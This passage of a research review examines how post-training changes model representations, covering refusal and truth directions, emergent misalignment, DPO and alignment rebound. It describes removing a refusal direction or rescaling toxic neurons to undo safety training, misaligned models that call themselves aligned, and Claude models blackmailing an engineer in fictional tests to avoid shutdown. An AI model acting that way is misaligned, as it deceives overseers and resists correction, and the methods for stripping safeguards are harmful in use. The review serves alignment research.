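Misaligned models also differ in how they describe themselves. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned one model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice always chose the aligned one, even though they answered 65% to 97% of test questions harmfully at least once in ten attempts. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every version.

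A defender of the persona selection model could reply that a malicious character might lie about itself. That is possible, but a theory that fits both a character that admits to being harmful and one that denies it did not predict either answer. Its defenders would need to specify in advance which training data produces a character that admits it. A single misalignment rate cannot settle this, because models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) found across eight models and 13 datasets.

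Harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to play different characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different characters also varied along fewer directions after insecure-code training than after secure-code training, most clearly in the final layers. These results suggest that fine-tuning changes the set of characters a model can play as well as which one it plays.

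Some harmful behaviour might not belong to any character the model simulates. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer as Bob about the Olympics and as Alice about everything else. The model would be hiding information it has, but neither character would be lying, so a persona vector for dishonesty might not detect it.

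## What fine-tuning changes inside a pretrained model

Post-training weakened OLMo's persona vectors but did not stop them from working, so a post-trained model still uses some of what its base model represented. How much it keeps depends on the concept. Post-training hardly changes the direction for truth, but it changes the direction for refusal a good deal. Most of the evidence on whether either direction would survive further training measures behaviour or prediction loss rather than the directions themselves.

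### Truth before and after post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version trained further with only supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's finished Instruct model. They reached the same conclusions about knowledge and truth with Mistral 7B.

They first looked for where the models store facts. They gave a model a false statement, "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one activation with the activation from the same position in a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France". If the model's verdict moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that position carried relevant knowledge. The maps of influential positions in the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher. This probably overstates the match, because the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing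 the maps.

Activations moved from the base model into its post-trained versions nearly always worked, but activations moved the other way often failed. Post-training therefore seems to add new representations of facts while leaving the old ones usable.

The truth direction is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. It was computed on five datasets and tested on a sixth, rotating through all six. The base model's direction classified the Instruct model's activations with 81% to 99% accuracy, on average 0.6 percentage points better than the Instruct model's own direction.

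The base model's direction also worked for steering the Instruct model. On a scale where 1 means that adding or subtracting the direction completely reversed the model's verdicts, the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90, and the Instruct model's own scored between 0.62 and 0.88. This is good evidence that a truth direction from pretraining still influences the model's answers after fine-tuning. The test covered only verdicts on simple statements, so it does not show whether the direction would transfer equally well to statements the model makes itself or to cases where the model has a reason to lie.

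### One direction for refusal

The idea of a refusal direction, which Minder and colleagues used, comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found such a direction in chat models by taking the same difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing it made a model comply with many harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

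If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, removing it means replacing every activation h with

h − (h · r) r

If r = (0.6, 0.8) in the toy model from the first section, the activation (2, 5) scores 5.2 along r. Removal subtracts 5.2r and leaves (−1.12, 0.84), which scores 0. The multiple of r that removal subtracts is each activation's own score, unlike in ordinary steering, which subtracts the same multiple from every activation.

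Du and colleagues extracted this direction from each version of Llama and tested whether it worked in later versions. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't", and used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests:

| Model | Direction from | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No change made | 21% | 1% |
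| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | No change made | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No change made | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in the Instruct model, and its cosine similarity with the directions from both post-trained versions was very low. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and they found the same in small models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

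The SFT model fits this conclusion less well. Adding the base direction made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests, so the direction transferred fairly well in one of the two tests. The other test is weak evidence about transfer, because even the SFT model's own direction lowered refusals only from 99% to 79%.

Refusal directions transfer better from a finished model to its base model than the other way around. Du and colleagues describe earlier work in which a refusal direction from a finished model also worked in its base model. A base model can therefore already turn that kind of activation into a refusal, and post-training may mostly teach the model when to produce the activation.

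### Recognising harm and refusing are different

Another possible explanation for the low similarity between the base and finished directions is that Du and colleagues compared a harmfulness direction in the base model with a refusal direction in the finished one. Their method compares harmful with harmless requests, whether or not the model refuses them. The base model refuses only 21% of harmful requests, so the direction found there may mostly reflect the harm in the request.

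Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, showed that fine-tuned models represent both harmfulness and refusal. They looked at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. They then examined the informative cases, in which a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

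Activations at the end of the request grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to accept still resembled the harmful requests it refused. Activations at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or accept, so the same request resembled the others it accepted. The researchers report in their slides that the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions is only about 0.1 for Llama 2.

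Steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes it refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request to bake a cake, the model normally answers "No". It answered "Certainly" after steering along the harmfulness direction, but generally still answered "No" after steering along the refusal direction. This is causal evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model judges a request, while the refusal direction mainly affects whether it declines.

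The distinction between recognizing harm and refusing helps explain some jailbreaks. Certain attacks suppressed the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. A detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The distinction may also explain why refusals broke down in Minder and colleagues' models when the chat format changed. If the refusal signal forms on the tokens after the request, replacing those tokens could disrupt refusals without affecting the harmfulness signal.

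The harmfulness signal was also more durable than refusal, and stayed largely unchanged when models were fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. A low refusal rate after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that a model no longer recognises harm.

The evidence only partly supports the view that pretraining teaches models to recognise harm and post-training teaches them to refuse. Sam and colleagues' base models separated harmful from safe web text, which supports the first half. But Zhao and colleagues studied post-trained models, and if the base direction represents harmfulness and post-training preserves it, adding it to the Instruct model should have caused many more refusals than the 8% in the table. A better test would extract both directions from a base model at matching layers and token positions, then repeat the cake experiment in the post-trained version of that model.

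Refusal also appears to involve more than one direction. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that models refuse through "cones", sets of directions in which any positive mixture of a few basic directions also controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals caused by a model's limitations. Yet steering along any of the 11 produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The study attributes this to a shared core of features, with other features affecting how the model refuses. If refusal uses several directions, that would also explain why removing one barely affected Du and colleagues' SFT model.

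*HARC* (2026) fine-tunes models to couple the separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so that an attack cannot easily suppress one and leave the other in place.

### How DPO suppresses toxic text

Finding a direction for a concept can show that a model still represents it, but not how post-training stops the model from acting on it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined this in GPT2-medium, a small 24-layer OpenAI model. They trained a linear probe for toxicity, then looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. Many of these neurons made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one neuron's output vector at the final layer lowered the toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

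DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, after training on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. It made the toxic neurons fire less but hardly changed the neurons themselves. Their output vectors still promoted the same words, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

A neuron has an input vector and an output vector, and it fires when the residual stream has a high dot product with its input vector. After DPO, earlier layers add a small offset that moves the residual stream away from the input vectors of the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues traced this offset to tiny changes in the output vectors of many other neurons.

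Most of those changes pointed the wrong way, towards the region that triggers toxic neurons. They still helped because GPT2's activation function usually gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative activation instead of exactly zero, which reverses the effect of a change in its output vector. Suppose an inactive neuron has an activation of −0.1, and DPO moves its output vector by 0.01 towards the toxic region. The neuron then moves the residual stream 0.001 away from that region. If 5,000 neurons do this, the small shifts add up to 5 units.

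To undo DPO, the researchers multiplied the input vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. For example, if the offset had reduced a neuron's dot product with the residual stream from 1 to 0.1, multiplying the input vector by ten would restore it to 1.

This shows that the toxic neurons still work after DPO, but not that their lower activity accounts for all of the drop in toxicity. Making these neurons ten times as sensitive might increase toxicity in any model, and the researchers do not report making the same change to the model before DPO. They also generated the toxic training examples by steering GPT2 with their own probe, so the DPO data may have been unusually well matched to the neurons they studied.

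Later studies of other models support the idea that training can suppress behaviour without removing what produces it. OLMo's persona vectors still worked after DPO, and Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested seem to hide knowledge. In the opposite direction, Zhao and colleagues found that training a model to comply left its recognition of harm in place. Du and colleagues found, however, that post-training also develops new representations of facts and apparently a new refusal direction, so it does more than bypass old mechanisms.

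The training method may matter too. Lee and colleagues contrast their result with earlier experiments on synthetic tasks, in which fine-tuning added "wrappers" in the late layers. They conjecture that DPO makes small changes in many places because its objective penalises departures from the original model's output. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so it may make larger changes in fewer places.

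### Do models spring back?

If post-training leaves old mechanisms in place, a little further training could bring them back. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the more specific claim that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. The paper calls this *elasticity*, which covers both pretrained models' resistance to alignment and aligned models' rebound when later training works against that alignment.

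Their theory treats a language model as a compressor, since better predictions allow shorter encodings. It considers a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a smaller one D₂ (alignment) and a much smaller one D₃ (later fine-tuning). Let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂, on a normalised scale. As D₃ grows, their theorem gives

change in γ₂ ≈ k × change in γ₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

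The relation holds only up to a constant factor. If pretraining used a trillion tokens and alignment a billion, k is 1,000, and the model gets worse on alignment data about 1,000 times as fast as on pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring, which represents the larger dataset, stretches much less.

The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, so it doesn't cover the effect of their order. Taken literally, it favours large datasets over small ones, whether a developer uses them early or late. Aligned stories that make up 1% of a pretraining corpus would still be a small dataset. Elasticity is therefore a weaker argument for intervening during pretraining than it first appears.

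To test whether models resist fine-tuning, Ji and colleagues saved three Llama models at successive points during supervised fine-tuning and collected each checkpoint's responses to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later checkpoints' responses, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier checkpoints' responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the difference ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

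They interpret this as a pull towards the pretrained model. A simpler explanation is that the later checkpoint has already learned everything the earlier one had, so it can easily predict the earlier one's responses. The two paths also use different target text, and one set may be easier for any model to predict.

In the rebound experiment, models were trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe responses, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models given more of the safe responses started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than models given fewer. Results were similar when positive and negative film reviews replaced the safe and unsafe responses. If the effect of the extra safe training had only worn off, the models should have ended up about equally safe, so the reversal needs some further explanation.

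The initial decline was also faster in larger Qwen models and in later pretraining checkpoints of TinyLlama, an open model. Ji and colleagues take this as evidence that rebound grows with model size and pretraining data. But more capable models may learn faster from any new examples, and training on unsafe text makes a model more likely to produce unsafe text whether or not it tends to return to its pretrained behaviour. Harmless data is a better test because it contains no examples of the behaviour that is supposed to return.

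Guan and colleagues ran something close to that test. Benign fine-tuning returned their DPO models to roughly their pre-DPO compliance rate, which is consistent with a rebound. But it also made the untreated models much more compliant, so a pull towards pretrained behaviour cannot fully explain the result.

Ji and colleagues measured losses and outputs, not activations, and they acknowledge that cost kept them from testing elasticity across all of pretraining and alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea of elasticity from whole datasets to individual training examples.

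### The same data, early or only at the end

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* compares early and late training more cleanly, though for specialist knowledge instead of safety. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) pretrained OLMo-1B on 200 billion tokens of general text. In some runs, they mixed in a specialist dataset (chemistry, symbolic music or mathematical proofs) of about 300 million tokens. They then fine-tuned every model on that same dataset.

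When specialist data makes up 5% of pretraining, a model sees 10 billion specialist tokens, or about 33 passes through the dataset. To keep the comparison fair, the other models could repeat the data during fine-tuning for as long as this reduced their loss on held-out specialist text.

Models with early exposure still did better. Their final loss on specialist text was 2.0% lower for music, 1.5% lower for proofs and 0.8% lower for chemistry. These differences are small, but models trained first on general text alone needed 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to match the music result, and 1.4 times as many for chemistry. Early exposure also improved accuracy on specialist tests by up to 6 percentage points.

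The main reason appears to be overfitting. During fine-tuning, a model sees only the specialist data and soon starts to memorise it, whereas the general text mixed in during pretraining limits memorisation. The model that had already seen the music 33 times overfitted less during fine-tuning than a model seeing it for the first time. Mixing general text into fine-tuning helped but did not eliminate the difference.

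Early exposure helped less when the corpus already contained related text. In a translation experiment with smaller models, the gain from early exposure rose from about 2% to 5% as the researchers reduced the share of ordinary Japanese text from 10% to 0.1%. Toxicity and deception are common in web text, so early examples of them might add little. Text in an AI assistant's own voice is probably rarer, so early exposure to it could matter more.

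The best time to introduce data also depends on how much of it there is. A music dataset of only 30 million tokens worked better when introduced in the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining than from the beginning, because repeating a small dataset throughout a long run leads to overfitting. Safety datasets vary widely in size, which could be one reason why studies disagree about when to introduce them.

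Baek and colleagues suggest that mixing in specialist data early leads to qualitatively different representations, but they did not examine activations. They also tested how well models learn specialist knowledge more directly than how well they retain it, because all their models finished with specialist training and had no later training that could erase it. Models that started fine-tuning with specialist knowledge forgot less of their general knowledge, because they needed less adjustment. To test whether early specialist knowledge lasts longer, one could take a model that saw specialist data early and one that saw it only late, bring both to the same specialist loss, train them on an unrelated subject, and compare how much specialist knowledge each forgets.

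### Late training that generalises

The case for early intervention would be weaker if a small amount of late training could change behaviour broadly and durably. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports results of this kind from Anthropic. They tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Training directly on similar dilemmas, using about 10,000 examples (30 million tokens) in which the assistant behaved well, initially reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced it to about 3%, and using 85 million tokens of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

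Just 3 million tokens of a different kind of data worked equally well. In these conversations, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude has no choice to make and no tools to act with, so the improvement had to carry over from advice to action. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader audit of misaligned behaviour, where direct training on dilemmas had helped little. The quality of the advice was essential, as the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution.

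Anthropic's researchers trained a base model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it ordinary chat training. Its blackmail rate in tests fell from 65% to 19%, even though this material did not target the test scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour to pretraining. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, so in unfamiliar situations the model seems to have fallen back on how AIs behave in pretraining text. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Unlike in elasticity, the old behaviour appears in situations that safety training didn't cover, without any further training to bring it back.

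The improvements also lasted through reinforcement learning, during which alignment continued to improve. This counts against the idea that small amounts of alignment training are always fragile. However, Anthropic's reinforcement learning includes environments that reward harmless behaviour, so it was an easier test of durability than neutral or hostile training would have been.

Lindsey (2026), also writing from Anthropic seven months later, assesses the field less favourably. *Interpretability team priorities update* says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the obvious method, training on cases similar to the test, generalised badly, and who needed many attempts to find data that worked better.

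Lindsey also gives a reason to look inside models when checking whether training has changed their aims or only their behaviour in familiar tests. Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so their outputs and written reasoning may reveal less about this. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. *Teaching Claude Why* shows broad changes in behaviour but does not establish which representations changed.

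### When post-training is no longer light

Most of the evidence that post-training is shallow comes from small training runs. Lee and colleagues' DPO run converged after about 6,000 pairs, and Ji and colleagues used at most 10,000 safe examples. The Llama 3.1 models in Du and colleagues' main comparison date from 2024. Reinforcement learning can now use compute comparable to pretraining, and it is unclear whether the same results would hold at that scale.

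There are good reasons to expect larger changes. The elasticity theorem assumes that the pretraining dataset is far larger than the alignment dataset. If they were about the same size, k would be close to 1 and the alignment data would lose its disadvantage. Lee and colleagues' explanation also depends on a penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to the original model's. A long fine-tuning run with a weak penalty or none could rewrite mechanisms that a short DPO run only bypasses.

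Compute is a poor measure of how much training changes a model's representations. In pretraining, every token provides a training signal, whereas in reinforcement learning a model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score for all of them, so much of the compute goes into generating text. If the tasks are mathematics and programming, training may also do little to alter representations of toxicity or truth.

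The available results are mixed. In OLMo, reinforcement learning weakened the persona vectors only slightly more than DPO had. In OpenAI's test of alignment documents, models differed less after reasoning training than in Tice and colleagues' original study, but the two studies also used different models and differed in the rest of their training. Neither experiment varied the amount of reinforcement learning.

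A useful study would save checkpoints throughout one long reinforcement learning run and test the base model's directions for truth, harmfulness and character traits at each. The tests would need to include steering as well as cosine similarity, because the base model's direction can still steer the model after the corresponding direction has rotated. Running the same tests with and without a penalty for departing from the original model would show whether large-scale training changes these representations or the penalty preserves them. Adding a short round of benign fine-tuning at each checkpoint would show whether safety behaviour becomes harder to undo with more post-training.
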